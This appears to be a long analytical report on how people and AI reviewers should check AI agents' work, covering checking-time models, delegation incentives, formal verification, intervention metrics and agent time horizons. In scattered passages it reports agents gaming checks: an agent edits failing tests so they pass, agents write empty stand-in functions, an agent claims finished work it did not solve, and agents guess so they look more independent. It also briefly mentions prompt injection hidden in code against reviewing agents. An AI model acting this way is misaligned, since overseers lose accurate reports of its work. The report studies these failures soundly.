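After V minutes of checking, the chance that a defect is present and still hidden is q · e^(−V/κ). The next minute has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding such a defect, which would save c − f minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile until

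q · e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − f)

The right-hand side is the threshold at which another minute of checking stops paying for itself. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it escape costs ten hours. The threshold is then 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of the AI's drafts have a serious defect, checking wastes time. Above that rate, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of q divided by the threshold:

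| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% of drafts |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% of drafts |

Between the first row and the second, the AI becomes ten times more reliable, but the same number of defects escape. The checker stops once the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, and a better draft reaches that point sooner. Better AI therefore speeds up the work at first, but improves the finished work only once the AI is good enough to go unchecked. Until then, one way to improve quality is to make defects easier to find, for example by having the AI link every figure to its source. Halving κ in this example would roughly halve the number of defects that escape.

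This constant escape rate is the model's most surprising result but also one of its least secure, because it depends on the assumed formula for finding defects. Lijo's simulations with other formulas give different escape rates. If the checker stops at the first defect, slightly more defects get through as the AI improves. The model also leaves out people's tendency to miss rare items when searching for them. If defects become harder to spot as they become rarer, κ would rise as the AI improves, and more of them would escape.

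### Why too much trust looks like speed

If the AI's error rate is 30% but the checker believes it is 3%, the checker spends 6.3 minutes on a draft instead of 17.8. This saves about 12 minutes, including the repairs that no longer happen, but defects escape from 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Once the time lost to those defects later is included, the average draft takes 33.5 minutes more than with proper checking. The loss from underestimating the error rate by a factor of m is κ(m − 1 − ln m), provided that the checker still does some checking. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten adds only about seven minutes, so it is much safer to trust the AI too little than too much.

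People who believe the AI makes fewer errors will check less, finish sooner and let more defects through. Unlike the constant escape rate, this pattern doesn't depend on how detection works. It makes the usage data behind the first view harder to interpret. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps by hand, perhaps because they have learned how reliable it is, but users who trusted it too much would also approve fewer steps.

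To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. Benchmark scores can't substitute for these checks because the threshold depends on the task and how serious its errors are.

An experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues gives some idea of how this works with people. They chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, they saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred, so AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. It isn't clear that the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much, because little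 was at stake and checking carefully may not have been worth their time.

Lijo also tested the model on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' quarterly reports. Some briefs had one figure deliberately changed to be wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

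When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. When the true rate was 30% but Lijo told the reviewer it was 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the 40. When told the correct rate, it missed none. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

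This was a small study of one AI model with its costs written into its instructions, and it provides no direct evidence about people. It also found evidence against routine checking. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's work cost more than twice as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the review corrected nothing. At those stakes, people could reasonably have skipped the review, but only because Lijo had already checked the 140 briefs.

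### When the checker doesn't pay for the defect

Lijo's checker counts the full loss from an escaped defect. Real checkers often don't, since much of the loss may fall on an employer, a customer or a colleague. If only 60 of the 600 minutes fell on the checker, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.85% to 10%. A self-interested worker would then pass drafts along unchecked even if one in eleven had a serious defect.

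*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest mathematically. A worker chooses whether to do a task or delegate it to AI, and how hard to check the result. The employer cares more than the worker about success and less about the worker's effort. The worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking. A tiny improvement in the AI or in the worker's ability to check can switch the worker from one of these to another.

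The default numbers in their example show how better AI can lead to worse work, even when everyone behaves rationally and knows how good the AI is. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer. For a worker who can't detect the AI's errors, delegating saves one point of effort but lowers the expected reward by 1.4 points, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating lowers the worker's expected reward by only 0.7 points and becomes the better choice. The employer then loses 1.3 points because the success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and recovers only 0.3 points from the reduced effort.

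Huang and colleagues conclude that in AI-assisted work, the ability to check matters more than the ability to do the task quickly. Their evidence is mostly theoretical. They illustrate their model with data on one clinician reading 38 sets of medical images. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but identified every finding correctly in 15 cases instead of 17. The difference of two cases is too small to test the model.

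*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation costs fall quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but human time and experience limit how far verification costs can fall. As a result, AI can cheaply do a growing number of tasks that are too expensive for people to check. AI's early successes were in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge a result within seconds, which they can't do for longer tasks.

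Firms that skip verification keep the savings, while customers and the public bear much of the risk. Competitors that check everything have higher costs, so they face pressure to check less. Catalini and colleagues also expect people's capacity to verify AI work to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so fewer of them will become experts if AI takes over those tasks. Their proposed remedies include legal liability for the harm that unverified systems cause and public investment in verification tools.

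Their paper gives a plausible reason for firms to skip checks but doesn't measure how often firms skip them. Its predictions depend heavily on verification remaining expensive human work. If machines could check other machines reliably, the gap between the two costs might not widen.

### Letting agents and proofs do the checking

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents can already replace mandatory human review. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their time reviewing code, and a change often waits more than a day for a reviewer. Studies at Microsoft found that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors in logic and comment mostly on style and minor issues. Monperrus expects review to get worse when agents write the code, because there is far more of it and it looks plausible. Reviewers end up approving it because it passes the tests. He proposes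 that independent agents review every change and call in a person only when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

Monperrus's argument partly supports the view he is responding to. He agrees that human review is the bottleneck, and his criticism of human review implies that many defects already get past it. If reviewers approve bad work, Patwardhan and colleagues' speedups are too high. His case that agents would catch what people miss is weaker. He presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence on AI reviewers comes from 2022 and 2023. Today's agents are far more capable, but fixing a known bug until the tests pass is a different task from noticing an unknown one.

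The main difficulty is that reviewers may share the author's blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of defects would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to create false confidence. Monperrus accepts the risk and suggests using several different models, plus specialized ones for security. He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to a reviewing agent in the code, and that no complete defense exists.

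The AI reviewers on the Bun port didn't stop agents from writing empty stand-in functions until Sumner gave them a rule against it. Checks that run the code give more independent evidence than another reviewer's opinion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a model submitted finished work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

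Tests check only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. In formal verification, someone states precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that it does, as with the Navier–Stokes result. This used to take too much work for most software. It took 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct.

AI has sharply reduced that cost. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did this work with a partner company, Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

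This is a strong answer to the claim that checking must remain slow human work. People no longer need to inspect the code line by line for the properties Claude proved, and more capable AI makes such proofs easier to produce. That is the opposite of the widening gap that Catalini and colleagues predict. But each proof covers only the exact property proved. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library computes the right answer.

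### Deciding what to specify

Proofs and automated review therefore shift human work from checking the result to specifying what it must do. Someone still has to choose which properties matter, state them correctly and decide how much risk is acceptable where no proof exists. Monperrus expects developers to spend more time specifying requirements and directing agents. He would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

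Even ordinary office work can be hard to specify. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models are better at handling missing details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine gaps itself and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. That could make the instructions much shorter, but someone still has to answer the model's questions.

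In the billing example, suppose the agent made no mistakes and a computer proved that the agent's code followed the specification. The engineer could skip the 45-minute review but would still have to write the 25-minute brief, and settling the rule for credit notes would still take ten minutes of people's time. Delegation would then make the job about seven times faster. If the finance department gave the wrong answer about credit notes, the proof would still hold, but customers would receive the wrong invoices.

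## The view that a horizon should state how much help was given

The agent in the billing example couldn't tell from the code whether the new tax rule covered credit notes. If the evaluation allowed no questions, the agent would have to guess and might fail. If it could ask one question, it might succeed. On a third view, the length of task an agent can finish depends on how much human input it gets, so neither result is its true horizon, and evaluators should measure that input and report it with the horizon.

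METR keeps people out of its tests, which makes results easy to compare, because otherwise a success might be due to a good hint. But people rarely use agents without helping them.

Help also benefits some agents much more than others. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compared the same models with and without human participation on 397 tasks in six areas, including coding, research and retail. Participation raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points on average and by 16.9 points for GPT-4.1, but some models couldn't make good use of it.

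*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how much help a person gave an agent that was trying to craft Minecraft-style objects. The person stepped in after a set number of failures. On the harder task, making a stone pickaxe, raising that number from one to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time when the person waited for five failures. The agent therefore needed some help with the pickaxe, but apparently only about a third of what it got when the person stepped in after one failure.

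### Completion with at most k interventions

Two measures from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, make the amount of help explicit. The *completion rate at k* is the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than k interventions on each. The *intervention load* is the total number of interventions on the tasks it completes. If there are n tasks and task i takes vᵢ interventions:

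Completion rate at k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

Intervention load = sum of vᵢ over the completed tasks

At k = 0, the agent works alone. With no limit on k, the completion rate shows what it can do when somebody is always available. Two agents can change places in between, as in this invented example with 100 tasks:

| Interventions allowed per task | Agent A completes | Agent B completes |
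|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 30 |
| 1 | 54 | 50 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 72 |
| *Intervention load* | *10* | *72* |

Agent A is better for work that runs overnight, and agent B is better if someone is around to help. Suppose each task would take a person an hour, and people redo every failed task themselves. Agent B then saves 16 hours of redone work but needs 62 more interventions, so it saves time overall if an intervention takes less than about 15 minutes.

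Kolluri and colleagues tested four agent designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They count an intervention when a person approves an action that has consequences. The simplest design needs approval for every such action. The other three need it only when fixed rules can't establish that the action is allowed. One of these three, Prudentia, also plans its work to need fewer approvals.

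With GPT-5 as the model, the simplest design completed 35.1% of tasks without approvals, 63.2% with at most one approval per task and 72.3% with no limit. Prudentia completed 72.7%, 79.5% and 80.0%, and its load was 7.3, compared with 52.0 for the simplest design. Better software thus let the same model finish about twice as many tasks without approvals. Allowing Prudentia more than one approval per task raised its completion rate by only 0.5 percentage points, so anyone who gave it more would have been supervising it too closely.

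With GPT-4o, allowing one approval per task changed the ranking of the designs. The design that did best alone improved only from 50.3% to 54.6% of tasks completed and fell to last place, while the simplest design rose from 28.0% to 63.1%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies had compared some designs at zero approvals with others at unlimited approvals, which made the designs with zero approvals look worse than they were.

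No person took part in these tests. The researchers counted the approvals that each run would have needed and assumed that a person would have granted them all. The agents had no limit on approvals, and an agent that knew it had only one might have planned differently. The load also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can have a low load partly because it completes fewer tasks. In most of the failed runs, the agent kept trying actions that needed approval without making progress, and a person would have had to notice this and stop it.

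The same approach would work for time horizons. Evaluators could fit METR's curve separately for each number of interventions, k, giving one horizon for an agent working alone, another for an agent with one intervention, and so on. But approvals are the simplest form of help, since the person only says yes or no. Answers and corrections also give the agent information, and their value depends on the information it already has.

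### When a question is worth asking

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks to an agent asking a question. The question interrupts a person, it can hold up the work until the answer arrives, and too many questions make people lose confidence in the agent. Asking is worthwhile when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs these drawbacks combined.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this comparison into a rule for agents. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person or machine can expect to do by learning something before choosing:

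Value of a question = expected result of the best choice after the answer − expected result of the best choice without it

Suppose the billing agent is 70% sure that credit notes keep the old rule. People would need 120 minutes to repair a wrong guess, but only ten minutes to answer a question. Guessing would take an average of 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes of their time, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, the average would be only six minutes, so it should guess. The two options take equal time when the agent is about 92% sure.

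If a wrong guess would reach customers and take 20 hours to fix, the break-even point rises to just over 99%, so no single confidence level is right for every decision. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without any tuning.

The rule works only if the agent has a reasonable idea of how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. It can't help an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions. Agents can also err by asking too many questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalizes them both for irrelevant questions and for gaps they never ask about.

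### What clarification restored in long tasks

Pu and colleagues tested how well agents notice and fill such gaps. They began with tasks from benchmarks of office work, programming and tool use that agents had already completed or made good progress on. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces that described the goal, constraints, inputs or background context. It also estimated how much each piece mattered and how easily an agent could guess it.

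The researchers then removed one or two pieces and ran agents on the shortened instructions several times. In some cases every run failed, in others the results varied, and in others the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The researchers discarded cases in which the shortened instructions described a different task, such as finding all users instead of users aged 18 to 34. This left 285 variants. Agents could ask questions of a second language model playing the user, which answered only about the missing pieces.

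On the 100 tool-use variants, removing information cut Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 100% to 47%. Being able to ask questions raised it to 78%. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 42% and recovered to 74%. Success means at least one of three attempts worked.

The researchers' choice of tasks exaggerates the drop. On half of these variants, agents had always failed without the missing piece. The starting figure of 100% also reflects selection, since the researchers kept only tasks that these models had already completed. New attempts with the full instructions would probably have scored slightly below 100%, so poor questions may not explain all of the remaining gap.

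In the other benchmarks, clarification helped much less or helped only some models. On the office tasks, it raised success by four to seven points. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%. Replacing a detail with vague wording could be worse than deleting it, because phrases like "the file" often led agents to confidently assume the wrong thing.

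Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. The gains in this table are in its average score for partly completed work over 300 tool-use runs:

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
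| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 extra questions between the first row and the second added 6.6 points. The next 80 added only 2.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reporting only the last row's result would hide how little the later questions contributed. An agent's instructions also partly determine how often it asks, so evaluators need to publish the instructions along with the number of questions.

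### Teaching once or helping every time

Some help makes later tasks easier. If a person shows an agent how to restart a failed calculation and the agent keeps the instructions, nobody should have to explain it again. Other help, such as deciding what to investigate, is needed in every project.

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *MatHarness* to analyze a materials science project. Their system of agents studied how the chemicals involved in making methanol affect where zinc atoms sit in a copper catalyst. It planned the calculations, ran them and wrote a paper in about two weeks. Specialists who worked with the team estimated that an experienced PhD researcher would have needed one to two months.

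Over 13,679 tool calls, people gave input 16 times, or about once every 850 calls. Four of these were technical, such as a fix for a fault that made a restarted calculation loop forever. The researchers turned all four into reusable instructions, and the problems did not come back. The other 12 were the original research question, two changes of goal and nine approvals at points where the project could have gone in different directions.

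If the technical lessons carried over perfectly, the average number of inputs per project over N similar projects would be 12 + 4/N, or 16 for one project and 12.4 for ten. But Fei and colleagues ran the system only once, so they haven't shown that the next project would need just 12. The system also started with procedures drawn from human experts, and the 16 inputs don't include the work of preparing them.

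*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of lasting lessons. The team built an agent that measures quantum devices at very low temperatures. Any message, however minor, that the operator sent after giving the agent permission to work alone counted as an intervention, unless it was resent because of a service outage. The team also separated the agent's *active time* from the time it spent waiting for a person or for a service to come back.

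In a blinded trial, the agent had to work out how the carbon layers were stacked in two graphene devices. An expert had already reached a conclusion about each device, but the researchers withheld it from the agent and its operator. The agent reached the same conclusion as the expert both times. It finished the second device in 12.9 active hours with no interventions.

On the first device, the agent stopped because of a safety concern about leaking current and waited 11.4 hours overnight for the operator to rule that the leak was acceptable. The session lasted 42.1 hours, including 16.2 hours of active time before the agent reached its conclusion. A single intervention can therefore take little of a person's time and still delay the work by half a day.

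Before this trial, Gomez and colleagues had the agent look for superconductivity in a different device. After one round of measurements, it wrongly concluded there was none. The operator sent one message pointing out that it hadn't covered the full range it could reach, and the agent then found the superconductor. The researchers added to the agent's written procedures a suggestion to cover the whole range before reporting a negative result. In the last of the six sessions, the agent found the superconductor and measured its properties in 12.6 hours without any operator messages.

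The agent also depended on a lot of help given before it started. For the graphene trial, its library held 29 procedures totaling about 45,000 words, along with worked examples and scientific papers. Claude Fable 5 measured the second graphene device both with this library and with only the software tools. Nobody intervened before it reached its conclusion in any of these sessions, and its conclusion about the layers was right each time. But an expert judged that the session without the library needed new measurements before it could answer the question. Recording only that the agent finished with zero interventions would miss both this difference in quality and the human work that went into the library.

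Human guidance can also be used to train the model. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes APOLLO, a method in which people occasionally advised an agent during runs that could last more than 30 hours. Two annotators guided Claude Sonnet 4 through 18 AI research tasks. They might check every ten minutes while it was writing a training program but only every six hours while the program ran, and they could leave it unattended while they slept. The software held their messages until the agent's next step, so the agent never had to stop for them.

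The researchers then trained another model, GLM-4.5, on the better steps from these runs and tested it on 20 different research tasks. It scored 21.86 out of 100, compared with 11.85 before training. A version trained on runs without human guidance scored only 12.66. The paper's abstract puts the advantage of guidance at 28%, but these scores put it at about 73%. With so few tasks, the average depends heavily on individual results, and one task accounts for about a quarter of the gain over the original model.

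Every language model learns from human work, so counting all such teaching against an agent would make little sense. Someone choosing an agent cares about the help they would have to provide themselves. GLM-4.5's training comes with the model, but another laboratory would have to write many of the procedures for its own instruments.

### What a count of interventions can hide

Interventions vary greatly in size. Someone who takes over halfway through and finishes the job has intervened only once. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. A person can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten, or approve each action separately. Approving the email once reduces the count from ten to one, but the person still has to read all ten items to do so responsibly. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) therefore uses four measures: how often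 people step in, the ratio of human steps to agent steps, when the human steps occur, and whether the person hands control back.

A hint can also contain most of the solution. At the extreme, a person could send the finished answer in one message, and the agent would get credit for completing the task at k = 1. The operator's message about superconductivity was much less specific, but an expert on the team had already found superconductivity in the device. Without that knowledge, people might have accepted the agent's negative result.

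Pu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting the simulated user supply only the information they had removed. When real people help, evaluators could give the same hint to a much weaker agent. If that agent also succeeds, the success is mostly due to the hint.

The helper's skill also matters. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experts rescued troubled sessions far more often than novices did. A company that tests an agent with its best engineers may therefore overestimate what other employees can do with it. To reduce this bias, evaluators can use several helpers who resemble the eventual users and report results for each.

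Even a perfect count of interventions would leave out the brief and the final review, which took more than half of people's time in the billing example. An agent can also keep its count low by guessing instead of asking. Wrong guesses lower the completion rate if the scoring program catches them. If it misses them, the agent looks more independent than one that asked, and the reviewer has more mistakes to find.

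## How errors build up and how often to check

How often a person should check an agent's work depends on how agents fail. If errors occur at a steady rate and each one spoils everything after it, regular checks save a lot of work, and an agent left alone will rarely finish a long task. If agents fix most of their own mistakes, or fail mainly on tasks they could never have done, regular checks take up people's time but prevent few failures.

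### The half-life model

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest account of steady errors. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human expert time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length H and a 50% horizon of h:

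Success rate = 2^(−H/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Ord explains that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Six 10-minute steps carry the same total risk as one 60-minute step, so dividing the task more finely doesn't change the success rate.

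Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

Horizon at p = h × log₂(1/p)

If h is five hours, which is close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the model gives an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours (5 × 0.322), a 99% horizon of about four minutes (5 × 0.0145 hours), and a 99.9% horizon of 26 seconds. If h is 40 hours, or about a work week, the 80% horizon is 13 hours and the 99% horizon is 35 minutes.

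### How well the model fits

When Ord proposed the model, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its 80% horizon was close to the prediction. The match has since become worse:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
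| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | a little over 1 hour |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that 80% horizons are between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts a little under a third.

Part of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this assumes better performance than it really had, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve. The recalculated figures are much closer to the half-life model, which predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours when the 50% horizon is 9 hours. Errors in the human times also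 flatten the curve, though METR is very unsure by how much.

Those failures on easy tasks are a problem for the half-life model, which predicts almost none. The model also fits human results poorly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

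### Whether the risk changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the formula has one extra number, k:

Success rate = 2^(−(H/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk falls over time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. The values were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

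This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and a k of 0.6 would complete about 20% of 20-hour tasks, compared with 6% under the half-life model. But it would do worse on short tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 45 minutes instead of 1.6 hours, and its 99% horizon would be 16 seconds instead of four minutes.

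Hamilton's curve fits the data no better than METR's, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 models he compared. But Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. So nobody can say with confidence how short a task has to be for an agent to be 99% reliable at it.

A more basic objection is that k can reflect differences between tasks rather than a change in risk during a task. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, giving it a half-life of 20 hours, and the other half suit it badly, giving it a half-life of one hour. The risk is constant within each task. Yet across all tasks, 27% of runs fail in the first hour and 19% of the remaining runs fail in the second, because most of the early failures are on the unsuitable tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

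Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves with the shapes that Ord, Hamilton and METR used cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task, however much data they are fitted to.

Zhao instead used repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two runs of a two-hour task are together as risky as one run of a four-hour task. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on both runs should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. That length should be less than half the horizon if the risk falls during a task, and more than half if the risk rises.

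For the strongest models in METR's data, it was typically about 70 to 75% of the ordinary horizon, which suggests rising risk. None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of falling risk for any model. In METR's original task set, all five of the strongest models showed rising risk even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, which makes it less likely that a shared technical fault caused both runs to fail. In the larger set from January 2026, nine of the ten strongest models showed rising risk when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

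Rising risk could mean that early mistakes make later ones more likely. It could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does, so a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one from the start. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart using METR's data because each task has only one length. They would need to run the same task at several lengths.

How to supervise an agent depends on why it fails. If mistakes compound, people should check more often late in a task, but if some tasks are beyond the agent, it is better to find that out early and take the task back. In METR's results, repeated runs of the same task mostly all succeed or all fail, which suggests that the choice of task explains a large part of the failures.

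### Errors that agents repair themselves

The half-life model counts only the mistakes that ruin the result, so an agent can make mistakes and still succeed. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake every 1.8 hours on average but repairs three quarters of them. An unrepaired mistake then occurs every 7.2 hours on average, which corresponds to a half-life of five hours. If the agent learned to repair seven eighths, its half-life would double, even though it made as many mistakes as before. The rate of unrepaired mistakes stays constant unless mistakes become easier or harder to repair as the task goes on.

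Agents do often recover. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands. They divided its successful runs into those that avoided a problem altogether and those that ran into it, diagnosed it and recovered. About three quarters were recoveries. (This isn't the recovery rate, which would also have to include the runs that failed.)

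Training on longer examples of another agent's work gave the model more practice at recovering, but only up to a point. When Dang and colleagues lengthened the examples from about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) to 12,000, the number of successful recoveries rose from 61 to 82. Lengthening them to 16,000 added only one more recovery, and the average recovery took 15 rounds of commands instead of 13.

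Failed commands are easier for an agent to correct because they usually produce an error message. METR's original paper found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones but still struggled where they got no clear feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise reports that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence. When the billing agent edited two failing tests so that they passed, it removed the evidence that could have led it to the fault.

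### The longest task worth delegating

The half-life model makes it possible to calculate an effective horizon. Suppose, as before, that people redo the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, and that the brief and the review take a fixed share r of the task's length. Delegation then saves time only if the agent's success rate exceeds r. Putting the half-life formula in place of the success rate gives:

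Break-even length = h × log₂(1/r)

Expected saving = H × (2^(−H/h) − r)

In OpenAI's GDPval figures, review took 27% as long as the task. With that share and a five-hour horizon, the break-even length is about 9.4 hours. The greatest saving, about 1.2 hours, comes on tasks of nearly four hours. Shorter tasks leave less time to save, and longer ones fail too often. A larger review share shrinks both figures:

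| Share of task time spent on brief and review | Break-even length | Best task length | Saving at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 2 hours |
| 27% | 9.4 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 2.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 75% | 2.1 hours | 1 hour | 7 minutes |

A longer horizon helps too. Doubling it to ten hours doubles the break-even length and raises the expected saving on a four-hour task from 1.2 hours to almost two hours. But the saving can't exceed 2.9 hours however long the horizon is, because the brief and the review still take 27% of the four hours.

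These figures are illustrative and assume a constant failure rate, in addition to the earlier assumptions that the review is perfect and failed attempts are worthless. They also assume that the brief and the review take a fixed share of the time for any task, although checking a week's work may take proportionally more or less time than checking an hour's. The 27% doesn't include the brief, only the review.

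The choice of curve matters less here than it does for the 99% horizon. With Hamilton's curve and k at 0.6, the break-even length rises from 9.4 hours to 14.4. The greatest saving is still about 1.2 hours, but on 5.5-hour tasks. Any of these curves will do for planning work that is easy to redo after a failure, but not for work that needs 99% reliability.

### How often to check in

So far, we have assumed that an error ruins the whole task. If a person checks partway through and catches the error, the agent loses only the work done since it made the error. More frequent checks reduce that loss but take more time.

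Operators of long-running computer programs face a similar problem. A crash can destroy days of work, so they routinely save the program's state, which is called checkpointing. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a crash. In 1974 John Young published a simple formula for the best interval between saves, which also works as a rough guide to how often to check an agent's work.

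Let c be the time a check takes, T the interval between checks and M the average time between errors. For each hour of work, checks take c/T hours. Errors occur 1/M times an hour, and each one spoils half an interval of work on average, because it is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks. The total loss per hour of work is:

c/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

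Best interval = √(2 × c × M)

For an agent with a constant failure rate, M is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so a five-hour half-life gives 7.2 hours. If a check takes five minutes, or 1/12 of an hour, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 1/12 × 7.2) hours, or about 66 minutes. For every hour of the task, checks then take about four and a half minutes, and spoiled work takes about the same. This calculation counts an hour of lost work as an hour of human time, as if a person redid it by hand.

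Check-ins help most on tasks longer than the break-even length. An agent with a five-hour half-life finishes only a quarter of ten-hour tasks alone. Writing the brief and reviewing the work take 2.7 hours, and redoing failed tasks adds an average of 7.5, so delegation takes slightly longer than doing the work by hand. With a check-in every 66 minutes, about an hour and a half of checks and repairs replaces the 7.5 hours of rework, and the total falls to 4.2 hours. These estimates assume that errors arrive steadily.

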